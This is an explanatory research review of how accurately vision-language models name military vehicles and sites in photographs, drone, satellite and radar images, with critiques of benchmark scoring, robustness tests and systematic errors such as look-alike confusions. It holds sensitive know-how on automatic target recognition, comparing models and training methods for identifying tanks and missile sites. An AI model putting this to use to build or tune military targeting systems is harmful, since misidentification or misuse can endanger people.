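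Model size accounts for only part of the improvement. A PE-Core model with 320 million parameters scored 81 percent, while CLIPA, another successor to CLIP, scored 56 percent with 304 million. Van Woerden and colleagues credit better training and data. PE-Core also received larger images, 336 pixels on a side compared with 224, which could have helped a good deal with vehicles that differ in small parts.

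Within one family of models, accuracy on the same photographs rose from about a third to nearly nine tenths. The original CLIP's score was therefore a very poor guide to what vision-language models could do in 2025, and the 2025 scores may now be out of date too. Both collections also consist of pictures from public sources, so a model trained on web images may have seen some of them or very similar ones.

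### How distance affects naming

Ranasinghe and colleagues ran the broadest test of models that write their answers. They compared 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading commercial models in 2024. A detector first cropped out anything that looked like a vehicle, and the model then named what was in the crop. Cropping avoids much of the loss of detail that comes from shrinking a whole frame.

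Only one of the three image collections is devoted entirely to military vehicles. It has 2,595 images of eight classes at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres. Another, made for developing driver assistance, contains visible-light and thermal road scenes with cars, lorries, pedestrians and street signs. The last has 200 computer-generated desert images with five general and three military classes.

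The table shows the models' accuracy on the military collection when they were prompted to describe the vehicle's attributes and reason from them, then named the vehicle freely. For the longest distances, Ranasinghe and colleagues report results only for this kind of prompt.

| Model | 1 km (%) | 2 km (%) | 3–5 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 | 69 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 66 | 31 |
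| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65 | 64 | 28 |
| CogVLM | 63 | 58 | 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49 | 46 | 15 |
| CLIP | 20 | 10 | 1 |

For the three commercial models, increasing the distance from 1 to 2 kilometres made almost no difference, but going beyond 2 cut accuracy by about half. This is roughly what one would expect if a vehicle at 2 kilometres still covered enough pixels to be identified. With the same camera, a vehicle at 4 kilometres is half as wide in pixels as it is at 2 and covers a quarter of the area. The last column combines distances from 3 to 5 kilometres, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell steadily or dropped sharply at some point. Supplying the list of names helped only slightly at that range, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34 to 36 percent.

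CLIP's accuracy of 1 percent, in the bottom row, is oddly low, since random guessing among eight classes would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Perhaps most of the failures were vehicles that the detector had missed, or answers that matched no class. The paper does not explain the low score, or how CLIP was tested given that it cannot write an answer.

### When a wrong name counts as correct

How far one can trust these scores depends on the rule that Ranasinghe and colleagues used for free answers, which accepts a model's most frequent keyword for each true class. If n(c, k) is the number of images of class c for which the model gave keyword k, and N is the number of all images, the rule as they describe it gives

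score = (1/N) Σ_c max_k n(c, k)

This formula measures how consistently a model uses one keyword for each class, whether or not the keyword is right. Here is an invented example with 100 images of each class.

| True class | "tank" | "howitzer" | "truck" | Correct by the rule | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Howitzer | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| Truck | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

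The rule gives a score of 255 out of 300, or 85 percent, while strict scoring gives 210, or 70 percent. The whole difference comes from the howitzers. The rule is a serious flaw in a test of reliability because a model scores higher the more regularly it makes the mistake, and a model that answered "vehicle" to every picture would score 100 percent.

The rule can also be too strict. If a model wrote "T-72" for 50 pictures of a T-72 and "Russian tank" for another 45, only the 50 would count. Ranasinghe and colleagues may have discarded obviously wrong keywords by hand, but they don't mention it, and they don't list the keywords or the results for each class. Readers cannot tell whether the rule raised or lowered the scores, or by how much.

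The tests with a supplied list offer a partial check on the scoring rule, because the model has to pick the true label itself. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o scored 69 percent at 1 kilometre with the list and 67 percent without it. Picking from eight names should be much easier than producing the right one unaided, so the small gap could mean that a generous rule raised the scores for free answers, though it could also mean that the rule did little harm.

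Another reason for caution is that the score gaps between the image collections barely vary from model to model. With ordinary prompts and free naming, all 13 models scored between 5.97 and 6.05 points higher on the desert images than on the road scenes. Simulated rain lowered every model's score on the desert images by between 2.96 and 3.03 points. Nine of the 13 scored almost exactly 9 points higher on the military vehicles at 1 kilometre than on the road scenes. The gaps should vary more than this, because the collections have different classes and kinds of image, and the models range from CLIP to GPT-4o. An adjustment that the paper does not describe might account for the pattern. Until somebody repeats the test, the paper's exact figures are weak evidence. The steep drop beyond 2 kilometres is easier to believe, because it is large and agrees with what is known about detail and distance.

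### Rain, snow and partly hidden vehicles

Rain seemed to have little effect in that test. GPT-4o's score fell from 64 to 61 percent, although it called a tank a boat in one badly degraded picture. Van Woerden and colleagues found much larger effects in 2025, when they systematically varied the amount of cover.

They drew grey marks over their 18-class photographs, covering from 0 to 100 percent of the image in steps of 5 percentage points. Some marks formed large connected areas, such as a block extending in from the left or six vertical bars. Others were thin streaks like rain or dots like snow, scattered over the whole picture. The scattered marks reduced accuracy far more. The 320-million-parameter PE-Core model lost 22 points of its 81 percent accuracy when bars covered 80 percent of the image, and 60 points when rain-like streaks covered the same share.

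This is probably because bars leave whole strips of the vehicle untouched, so a turret edge or a few road wheels may remain intact, while streaks break up every part at once. Heat maps of the regions that influenced an older CLIP model fit this explanation. Under the sliding block, the influential regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. Under rain, they began to spread into the background at 20 percent cover, and at 70 percent most of them were outside the vehicle. However, the researchers show only a few such maps.

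Normalised area under the curve (NAUC), the measure used to compare models, is a model's average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by its accuracy on clear images. The division makes weak models look robust to cover. The original CLIP and PE-Core both have an NAUC of 60 percent under snow, though CLIP's accuracy on clear images is less than half of PE-Core's. Multiplying NAUC by clear-image accuracy recovers the average accuracy over all levels of cover, which is what a user would care about.

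| Model | Clear images (%) | NAUC, snow (%) | Average accuracy, snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 34.8 | 60.0 | 21 |
| CLIPA (ViT-L/14) | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30 |
| CLIPA with a newly trained final layer | 84.0 | 36.0 | 30 |
| CLIPA fully retrained | 93.3 | 44.5 | 42 |
| PE-Core (ViT-L/14) | 81.0 | 60.4 | 49 |
| PE-Core (ViT-G/14) | 88.5 | 71.4 | 63 |

The three CLIPA rows are the most useful for anyone planning to adapt a model to military images. Training only a new final layer raised accuracy on clear images by 28 points (32, according to the paper's abstract) but did not raise average accuracy under snow. At 30 percent snow cover, the adapted model was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the unadapted model. Retraining the whole model worked better. Van Woerden and colleagues write that it "still falls short" of the original's robustness, but this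 is a result of the division used to calculate robustness. The retrained model's actual accuracy under snow was at least about as good as the original's at every level of cover.

PE-Core did better under snow than the retrained CLIPA, even though it had no military-specific training and scored lower on clear images. Anyone choosing between the two models from their scores on clear images would therefore have picked the wrong one for snow. It is uncertain how far this holds outdoors, because real rain also blurs and dims an image, while the grey marks in the test images only cover parts of it. The researchers also ran each test only once.

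### Models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well the newest models name military vehicles in ground or drone images. The most recent models with published results are the small Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 models that Barkley and colleagues ran on a laptop. For large commercial models, the results stop at GPT-4o and its contemporaries. In August 2026, the *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* still listed using unmodified vision-language models as an "underexplored direction" for future work. Its results for other kinds of detector favoured further training on military images, particularly for small objects and aerial views.

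*Drone-PUR* (2026), published in October, tested newer models on a related task, answering multiple-choice questions about general scenes filmed from drones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest among the general-purpose models with 66 percent, ahead of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best model the researchers ran on their own machines, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, scored 58 percent. On one group of questions, Gemini scored 70 percent and every other general-purpose model scored less than 50. These models evidently still had trouble with drone images, but the questions cover much more than naming, and none of the three commercial models was its maker's strongest by December.

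Scores on ordinary objects are much higher. In Roboflow's *Visual Identification Benchmark* (2026), which the company last updated in November, the median score of 73 models is 86.5 percent, and 13 models score 95 percent or more. The test has only 32 samples, so a score of 95 percent or more in a single run means at most one mistake.

The newest models may be better at naming vehicles than those of 2024. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models have recently become much better at working out where a photograph was taken, and attributes this to better vision and knowledge of the world. Naming a vehicle depends on both. But scores on common benchmarks are a poor guide to the size of any improvement because these benchmarks, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, mainly test reasoning and language.

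## How accurately do the models read satellite and radar images?

General-purpose models count objects in satellite images much better than they name them. Models trained for a single task on overhead imagery have scored between 80 and 98 percent, but the tests left out much of what makes the task hard.

### What changes from above

Different types of vehicle can look nearly the same from above because the road wheels and the side of the hull are hidden. The hull of a T-72 tank is only about 0.2 metres longer and 0.4 metres wider than that of a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, so at 0.3 metres per pixel they differ by less than one pixel in length and just over one in width. Telling them apart then depends on the turret and gun, which are small in the image. Vehicles seen from above may also point in any direction, whereas nearly all ground photographs show the wheels at the bottom.

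Shadows give back some of the missing side view. On flat ground the length of a shadow is

L = h / tan(e),

where h is the height of the object and e the angle of the sun above the horizon. A tank 2.2 metres high casts a shadow of 3.8 metres, or 13 pixels, when the sun stands at 30 degrees, but only 1.3 metres, or 4 pixels, at 60 degrees. A long shadow on pale ground can show the shape of a turret or a raised gun barrel that is hard to make out against the roof. On dark soil or under trees there may be no visible shadow, and a viewer who takes the shadow for part of the hull will misjudge the vehicle's size.

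Satellite and aerial images are also less common in the training data of vision-language models, according to *Good at Captioning, Bad at Counting* (2024). *Foundation Models for Remote Sensing* (2025) adds that labelled overhead images are expensive to produce and that large public collections are uncommon. A model may therefore have been trained on thousands of side views of a T-72 but almost no overhead views paired with its name.

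### Counting aircraft and naming them

The clearest comparison of how well models count objects with how well they name them uses aircraft, and appears in *Agentic Broad-Area Search*, a chapter in the conference volume *Applied Imagery Pattern Recognition*. One of the researchers, Tanner, who works for the AI data company Innodata, summarises the results in a company article, *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model* (2026).

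The team asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to count the aircraft in 300 small satellite images and sort them into seven categories. None of the models had been trained for the task. The images came from RarePlanes, a public collection in which each pixel covers about 0.3 metres. *RarePlanes* (2020) describes ten labelled attributes for every aircraft, which researchers can use to build their own classes.

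| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model (%) | Most other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | nearly 88 | 74–80 |
| Naming the category | about 55 | 25–33 |

Random guessing among seven categories would be right 14 percent of the time. Tanner does not say how common each category was, so a model that always chose the most common one could have done better, perhaps even better than some of the nine models.

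Large and small civil transport aircraft were among the hardest to tell apart. The difference is size, and the models had no information on how much ground a pixel covered. Tanner points out that a Boeing 737 is about 40 metres long and should therefore span roughly 130 pixels. Tanner argues that current models cannot reason this way because they lack a "world model", an internal representation of how the physical world works. On this view, neither prompting nor data explains the gap between counting and naming.

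The results don't establish that. Without a scale, an image of one aircraft on bare concrete doesn't show how large the aircraft is, and a human would also have trouble unless a car or something else of known size stood nearby. Tanner reports early signs from a follow-up study that better prompts improve the results. The study tries, among other things, telling the model the scale. If knowing the scale is what helps, part of the failure was due to missing information. The gap between counting and naming is also smaller than Tanner suggests. The article contrasts 87 percent for counting with 33 percent for naming, but those figures come from different models. For Gemini alone, the gap is about 33 percentage points.

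For vehicles, the most useful result is that the two scores can differ so much. An analyst who confirms that a model counted twelve vehicles correctly still knows little about whether it named them correctly. Knowing the scale should help a model tell cars from heavy lorries, but it is unlikely to help much with telling tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, which are nearly the same size.

The percentages don't apply to military vehicles, which are probably harder to identify. In these images a tank is less than a fifth as long as a 737. An aircraft's wings, tail and engines also form a pattern visible from above, while most vehicles look like rectangles. Airliners park in the open, which military crews try to avoid.

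### Crowded scenes and rare types

Even the good counting scores depend on the scene. *GEOBench-VLM* (2025) is a large set of multiple-choice questions about satellite and aerial images. In one example, 13 models had to count the vehicles in a crowded image. None chose the right number from the five options, with seven answering 103 and six answering 69. In another, only three of the 13 correctly counted a single pickup truck. Across all the counting questions, which also cover objects such as damaged trees and buildings, GPT-4o was off by an average of 69.5 objects, one of the smaller average errors. Images with hundreds of objects no doubt account for much of this error, but vehicle parks can also be crowded.

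Counting has probably improved since then. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, which the company updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8 percent and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3 percent. Given the RarePlanes results, though, a high counting score is weak evidence that a model can name objects correctly.

The highest overall accuracy on *GEOBench-VLM* was 41.7 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the type of scene correctly 76 percent of the time but averaged 30 percent over 15 classification tasks. A model can evidently recognise a harbour or a stadium from above and still do little better than chance on finer distinctions.

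The paper's supplement discusses four examples of identifying an object's type. The models did well on an Atago-class destroyer and a small civil transport aircraft, but none recognised a Murasame-class destroyer or the aircraft carrier Garibaldi. The researchers think this is because these two ships are rare in training data and share features with other ships. Four selected images can't test that explanation, but it is more plausible than a lack of pixels, since both ships are over 150 metres long. Rarity would also matter for military vehicles, because training data may include far more pictures of one tank than of a similar one.

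The models also tended to make the same mistakes. For example, 12 of the 13 called a ferry terminal a harbour, so a majority vote among several models would have made the wrong label look well supported.

### A small model trained on missile sites

Further training can change the results a great deal, as Köksal and Alatan (2025) found in *MilChat* with surface-to-air missile sites. Their model had to recognise a whole installation from its layout, such as a ring of launch pads joined by roads, but did not have to name any vehicles.

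The researchers started with Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, and 318 satellite images of 129 sites that a military imagery expert had checked. For civilian examples, they used images around randomly chosen cities. They first trained the model on written explanations that work from visible features to a conclusion. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for using words such as "missile" when describing military sites and for avoiding them when describing civilian areas.

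The test used 203 military and 100 civilian images. Each model wrote a free-form description of each image, and the researchers counted the image as flagged if the description contained "military", "missile" or "silo".

| Model | Military images flagged (%) | Civilian images flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| MilChat-R1, the final version | 80.8 | 2 |
| LHRS-Bot, adapted to satellite images | 40.4 | 0 |
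| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, before the extra training | 19.2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3 | 1 |
| o1 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 7.4 | 1 |
| GeoChat and RS-LLaVA, adapted to satellite images | 0 | 0 |

MilChat flagged 164 of the 203 military images, a recall of 80.8 percent. The paper also reports a precision of 98 percent, but that figure is the share of civilian images that the model did not flag. Precision is usually defined as the share of flagged images that are military, which was 164 of 166, or 98.8 percent, in a test where two thirds of the images were military.

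The comparison with the general models is less fair than it looks because of how Köksal and Alatan chose the test images. They had already asked Qwen2-VL-72B to describe the military images, and it had mentioned nothing military for 188 of the 203 used in the test. Its score of 7.4 percent therefore follows from the selection, which probably also lowered the scores of other models that have trouble with the same images.

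Asking an open question affects the results even more. When Köksal and Alatan asked Qwen2-VL-72B directly whether an image showed a military area, it recognised 245 of the 318 military images, compared with 101 when they asked it to explain the image. So for at least 144 images, it answered the direct question correctly but didn't identify the military area when asked to explain the image. They consider the direct question too strong a hint. This concern is reasonable, because a model that tends to answer yes would do well on military images, and they don't report how often it also said yes to civilian ones.

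MilChat's training rewarded it for mentioning anything military. A version trained with these rewards alone, without written explanations, flagged 158 of the 203 images, up from 39 before training. Part of what the model learned may therefore have been to mention military subjects more often. Measuring how much better it is at seeing missile sites would require asking the general models the direct question about the same 303 images.

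Another weakness is that the civilian images come from cities and their surroundings, while the missile sites are mostly in remote places. A model could treat any cleared, fenced patch of remote land as military and still raise few false alarms on these images. Two false alarms in 100 city images therefore don't show how it would handle quarries, oil wells or wind farms. Köksal and Alatan report that industrial facilities and circular fields can mislead the model.

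### Radar images and the 98 percent

Radar images are even less like the photographs that general models learn from. GEOBench-VLM includes some radar images, but each pixel covers 10 metres, which is longer than a tank, and the questions are about climate zones and earthquakes.

Researchers who study vehicle recognition have long relied on MSTAR, a collection of synthetic aperture radar images that American military and government laboratories made in 1995 and 1996. Each standard image is 128 pixels square with one target in the centre, so a classifier doesn't have to find the vehicle before identifying it.

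Ramirez and colleagues used this collection to retrain LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, to identify 11 targets: nine military vehicles, a bulldozer and SLICY, a simple geometric object built for radar tests. They trained it on 3,112 images and tested it on another 2,778. Its best result was 98.2 percent correct, or about 51 mistakes.

That figure comes from the best of five saved versions of the model, which scored between 92.6 and 98.2 percent and averaged 95.8. The researchers chose the best version by its score on the test images, and they warn that a version chosen this way may not do as well on new data. The choice made little difference here, because when they trained the model three more times to write short captions and used the final version from each run, it scored between 97.0 and 98.1 percent.

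The similarity between the training and test images is a more serious problem. Both sets show only one vehicle of each type, with the same serial number. The radar imaged it at a downward angle of 17 degrees for the training set and 15 degrees for the test set. This is the standard way to divide MSTAR, but the two-degree difference changes the picture very little. A radar shadow is the area behind an object that the pulses cannot reach, and its length follows the same formula as a shadow in sunlight, with the radar's angle in place of the sun's. The shadow of a tank 2.2 metres high grows from 7.2 metres in the training images to 8.2 metres in the test images.

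The test therefore measures whether the model can recognise one particular T-72 from a slightly lower angle. The 98 percent result is poor evidence of whether it would recognise another T-72 that carried fuel drums or extra armour, had its turret turned, or stood on different ground.

The training also removed much of what distinguishes a vision-language model from an older classifier. When asked whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, the retrained model nearly always replied with a memorised caption. Each caption starts with the vehicle's name, as in "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", and the name determines the rest, whatever the image shows. If the model mistakes a wheeled carrier for a BMP-2, it will also describe the vehicle as tracked.

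At the end of the first experiment, the model gave names of vehicles that don't exist, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28", apparently by combining parts of real names, but these mistakes are easy to catch.

### What the background can give away

A classifier can score well on MSTAR without relying on the vehicle if something else in the image, such as the ground, correlates with the label. Soil and grass scatter radar pulses in patterns that differ from place to place. If a vehicle stood on the same patch of ground in the training and test images, a model could learn to recognize the patch instead of the vehicle, and its accuracy would then drop on images of the vehicle elsewhere.

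Ramirez and colleagues suspected a shortcut of this sort after finding that the BMP-2 and the BTR-70 accounted for most of their errors. The two are an odd pair to confuse, since the BMP-2 has tracks and the BTR-70 has eight wheels. The BTR-70 looks far more like the BTR-60.

The images of the confused pair, the BMP-2 and BTR-70, both came from the collection at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, while most of the other targets came from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They were also the only two targets whose images the researchers had to convert to JPEG themselves, because ready-made files did not exist. The model may have learned to associate a certain compression pattern with these two vehicles. It could then separate them from the other nine targets without using the vehicle's appearance, but it would still need another way to tell them apart from each other.

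Ramirez and colleagues do not settle whether the site or the file conversion caused the errors. The conversion seems more likely, because the BTR-60 images also came from Redstone but had ready-made files, and the BTR-60 was not among the main sources of error. The team plans to use lossless files for every target in future work.

Recognising the site could not produce the high score by itself. A model that used only the site, Redstone or Eglin, and always chose the most common target there would be right for 470 of the 2,778 test images, or 17 percent. If every vehicle sat on a distinct patch of ground, however, the background could in principle identify all of them.

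A tester can measure the effect by blanking out the vehicle and its shadow and asking the classifier to name what was there. With 11 targets of roughly equal frequency, a model that had learned nothing from the background should be right about a tenth of the time. A second test is to place each vehicle on another vehicle's background, which would lead a model that relies on the background to name the wrong vehicle. Ramirez and colleagues ran neither test, so their study cannot show how much of the 98 percent depends on the vehicles.

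## Which errors are systematic, and what causes them?

The table lists six kinds of systematic error, one of which occurs when a model relies on the background instead of the vehicle. Researchers have tested few of the six on military vehicles, and for some the evidence comes entirely from studies of birds, buildings or text.

| Error | Likely cause | Sign in a confusion matrix | Evidence on military vehicles |
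|---|---|---|---|
| A rare type gets the name of a famous one | The famous type is more common in training data | The famous type's column is too full | None; inferred |
| A look-alike gets the wrong name | The two vehicles share parts | Errors collect in the cells linking the two classes | A few small tests |
| The surroundings decide the label | The object and the setting often appear together in training data | Errors differ between settings | Single examples; otherwise inferred |
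| An intact vehicle gets the label "destroyed" | Unclear | One of the two error cells is much fuller | One test on video-game images |
| An unlisted vehicle gets a listed name | The list or the scoring rule leaves no better option | None, unless the matrix has a row for unlisted vehicles | Mostly inferred |
| The prompt suggests the answer | Its wording makes one name more probable | The suggested name's column fills up | One small test, with little effect |

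### Rare types and famous names

The T-64 is a Soviet tank that looks much like the better-known T-72. If a model's training data contained far more pictures captioned "T-72", the model may call a T-64 a T-72 when the image is ambiguous. This is inferred from findings on other subjects, because nobody appears to have compared how often military vehicles occur in training captions with how accurately models name them.

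For those subjects the link is well established. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared the frequency of concepts in four collections of captioned images with accuracy on 17 sets of test images, and concluded that frequency determines performance. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes the relationship for CLIP-style models as log-linear:

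accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n,

where n is the number of training captions that mention the class, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same number of points. If b were 10, going from 1,000 captions to 10,000 would raise accuracy by 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 90,000 captions.

The same paper tested the effect of showing a model rare concepts more often during training. The model was more accurate on them than one trained on twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common concepts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves. But the log-linear pattern describes averages over groups of 40 classes, and some common classes still scored badly.

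A model with a good average score can also do very poorly on rare classes. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, report that CLIP scores 60 to 80 percent overall on a standard set of everyday photographs but under 10 percent on more than ten of the set's classes, including the night snake. They measured how rare these classes were by counting captions that used any synonym of the class name. A count for military vehicles would also need to include synonyms, since the ZSU-23-4, for example, is also called the Shilka.

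Adding examples of specialised classes to the training data helps. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with a version of InternVL, an open model, in *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models*. They also changed when the model was trained on those examples. Its score on open-ended questions rose from 28 to 55 percent for birds and from 17 to 32 percent for aircraft.

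Uneven accuracy probably has causes other than how often each type of vehicle appears in captioned pictures. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA true-or-false questions about types of bird, and its accuracy ranged from nearly 90 percent for some types to about 30 percent for others. Further training on equal numbers of each type made accuracy high for all of them, so the difficult types were learnable. Nearly all the types had been almost absent from LLaVA's image training data, so Yu and colleagues attribute much of the unevenness to the language model, which had learned more about some birds than others from text. By the same reasoning, a tank that often appears in news reports could be easier for a model to identify, even if few captioned pictures show it.

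A subject's popularity is a convenient substitute for how often it appears in training data, which is hard to count. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that popularity on Wikipedia correlates strongly with frequency in one openly published body of training text, although popularity is an unreliable guide for obscure subjects.

Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used Wikipedia page views to test whether fame helps models estimate when a building was constructed. Gemini 2.0 Flash dated 58 percent of the most-viewed buildings to within five years, but only 24 percent of the least-viewed. Conventional image classifiers did somewhat worse on the most-viewed buildings than on the least-viewed, so the famous buildings were evidently not easier to date by appearance. Gemini probably recognised many of them and recalled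 their dates.

This shows that a model can do better on famous subjects, but not that it mistakes obscure subjects for famous ones. A photo-location test that Anthropic published in September 2026 includes a case closer to that mistake. Given a photograph of a Cape Town pub called the Stags Head, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fixed on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 went back and forth before settling on Melbourne. Mythos 5, a stronger model, correctly answered Cape Town. This is only one example, but it shows that a famous match can outweigh the other clues in a picture and that a stronger model may avoid the mistake.

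### Look-alikes that share parts

Like a tank, an excavator has tracks, and its cab sits on them much like a turret. Barkley and colleagues think these shared features explain why their detector labelled excavators as tanks, a mistake that most of the vision-language models then corrected. In an example from Ranasinghe and colleagues, a vision-language model itself made a similar mistake, labelling a thermal image of an armoured personnel carrier "tank". It gave the right answer when the prompt told it to describe the vehicle's attributes first.

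In tests on birds, InternVL3 chose the right name 91 percent of the time when the options came from different genera, such as albatross and gull, but 61 percent when they were species of the same genus, which look more alike. When Yu and colleagues also asked it about individual features, it correctly answered 71 percent of questions about length, 50 percent of those about pattern and 31 percent of those about shape. These figures are not strictly comparable because the number of options varied between questions. Still, a weakness in recognising shapes would matter for military vehicles, whose types differ mainly in the shape and position of the turret and gun.

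In a confusion matrix, errors between look-alikes collect in one or two cells, while errors on an unfamiliar class may scatter across the row. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in small models tested on 96 animal species. The models recognised the mule deer only 3.1 percent of the time because they confused it with another deer of the same genus. They recognised the aardvark 17.1 percent of the time and otherwise mistook it for a range of unrelated animals.

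The deer result probably reflects a preference for one name as well as the similarity between the two deer. A model that could not tell them apart and had no preference for either name would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 3.1 percent suggests that the model nearly always chose the other name. A T-64 could be misidentified in the same way, since it looks like the T-72 and is less famous.

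### Surroundings and condition

Models can also rely on what usually appears near an object. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two words go together in training captions with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they do so more often. Dividing by the frequency of each word separates the effect of an unusual combination from that of a rare object.

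Researchers generated 200,000 images of object pairs and asked CLIP to name one object in each. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the least associated 5 percent of pairs than for the most associated 5 percent. Pasting a small picture of an out-of-place object into real photographs lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Larger versions of CLIP had almost the same problem, and LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images, also did worse on questions about unusual combinations. These are older models, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

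Two mistakes fit this explanation. GPT-4o labelled a tank in heavy simulated rain "boat", and the reason it gave, quoted by Ranasinghe and colleagues, mentioned "the surrounding water". In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025), LLaVA labelled an oak "apple" and mentioned the grassy area around it. Such reasons only hint at the cause, because the model generates them as text like any other answer.

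Other evidence suggests that backgrounds matter little in clear pictures. When Yu and colleagues turned the background grey in photographs of dogs, the accuracy of two models fell by less than two points. Changing the dog's colour lowered their accuracy by 7 to 9 points in multiple-choice questions. The dogs were probably large and sharp enough to identify without context. The background is likely to matter more for a small or blurred vehicle, but nobody has measured by how much.

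A confusion matrix for all images together can hide errors caused by a vehicle's surroundings. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 howitzers as tanks. If 18 of those errors come from the 50 howitzers that stood beside tanks and only 2 from the 50 that stood alone, the surroundings are a likely cause. The tester can see this difference only by making a separate matrix for each setting.

What a model has learned about familiar objects can also override what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as the stripes on an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. The models averaged 17 percent accuracy across seven kinds of picture, and removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

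In the test by Barkley and colleagues, the larger Gemma model labelled 12 of 20 intact vehicles as destroyed. The researchers mention that mud can resemble charring. The model may also have learned to associate smoke and rubble with wrecks, because many captioned photographs of tanks in such settings show wrecks, but nobody has tested this. There are also plausible reasons for a model to make the opposite error and describe a wreck as an ordinary tank, so a tester has to measure which way each model errs.

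### Unlisted vehicles and leading prompts

When the right name is missing from a list, the best answer is "unknown", but models seem to choose such options too rarely. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models text-only questions with one famous wrong answer, two obscure wrong answers and "None of the above", which was correct. The models chose "None of the above" 11 percent of the time and the famous answer 34 percent. That leaves 55 percent for the two obscure answers, or about 27 percent each. Fame had some effect, but the larger problem was that the models chose even obscure wrong answers more often than "None of the above".

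*TerraIncognita* (2025), a paper on new insect species, uses the term "taxonomic overreach" for naming a species when the image supports only a broader group. Labelling a vehicle "T-72" when only tracks and a turret are visible is the same kind of mistake.

In the closest test on military vehicles, van Woerden and colleagues left one vehicle out of CLIP's further training, and CLIP then rarely recognised it. This suggests that a model will readily assign an unfamiliar vehicle to a class it knows. No one has measured how often it would do so if the list of classes included an "unknown" option.

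Scoring can also force an answer into a listed class. Kisel and colleagues matched unlisted names to the nearest listed ones, and for Qwen3-VL the match was correct in 39 percent of these cases. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring rule, since it can assign a sensible but unlisted name to the wrong class.

A leading prompt can do more harm when it suggests the name of a look-alike. *FishNet++* (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL whether a named species was present in an image, using random wrong names in one version of the test and the names of look-alikes in the other.

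| Wrong names used in the test | "Yes" to the correct name (%) | "Yes" to a wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random species | 81 | 33 |
| Look-alike species | 56 | 65 |

When the wrong names were chosen at random, a "yes" was about 2.5 times as likely for the right name as for a wrong one. When the wrong names were those of look-alikes, a "yes" was slightly more likely for a wrong name, so it was no evidence that the name was right. A "yes" to "is this a T-72?" could be just as uninformative when the vehicle is either a T-72 or a T-64.

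The only comparable test on military vehicles, by Barkley and colleagues, was more encouraging. The models rejected most of the detector's false tank labels, though many of the mislabelled vehicles, such as lorries, looked quite unlike tanks. A tester can check for the effect by suggesting different names for the same images and seeing whether the wrong answers change to match the suggested name.

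### Telling bias from noise

Random confusion between two equally common classes should produce about as many errors in one direction as in the other. The tester can therefore compare the two off-diagonal cells for the pair. If there are n errors in total and m of them are in the fuller cell, the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

P = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

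where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the same as the chance that n coin tosses come out at least that unevenly. For an even split, P is simply 1.

Here is the test applied to the two Gemma models, for which Barkley and colleagues used equal numbers of vehicles in each class.

| Model and task | Errors in one direction | Errors in the other | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, condition | 12 intact labelled destroyed | 0 destroyed labelled intact | 0.0005 |
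| Gemma3-4B, condition | 17 intact labelled destroyed | 4 destroyed labelled intact | 0.007 |
| Gemma3-12B, type | 6 tanks labelled fighting vehicles | 0 fighting vehicles labelled tanks | 0.03 |
| Gemma3-4B, type | 4 tanks labelled fighting vehicles | 5 fighting vehicles labelled tanks | 1 |

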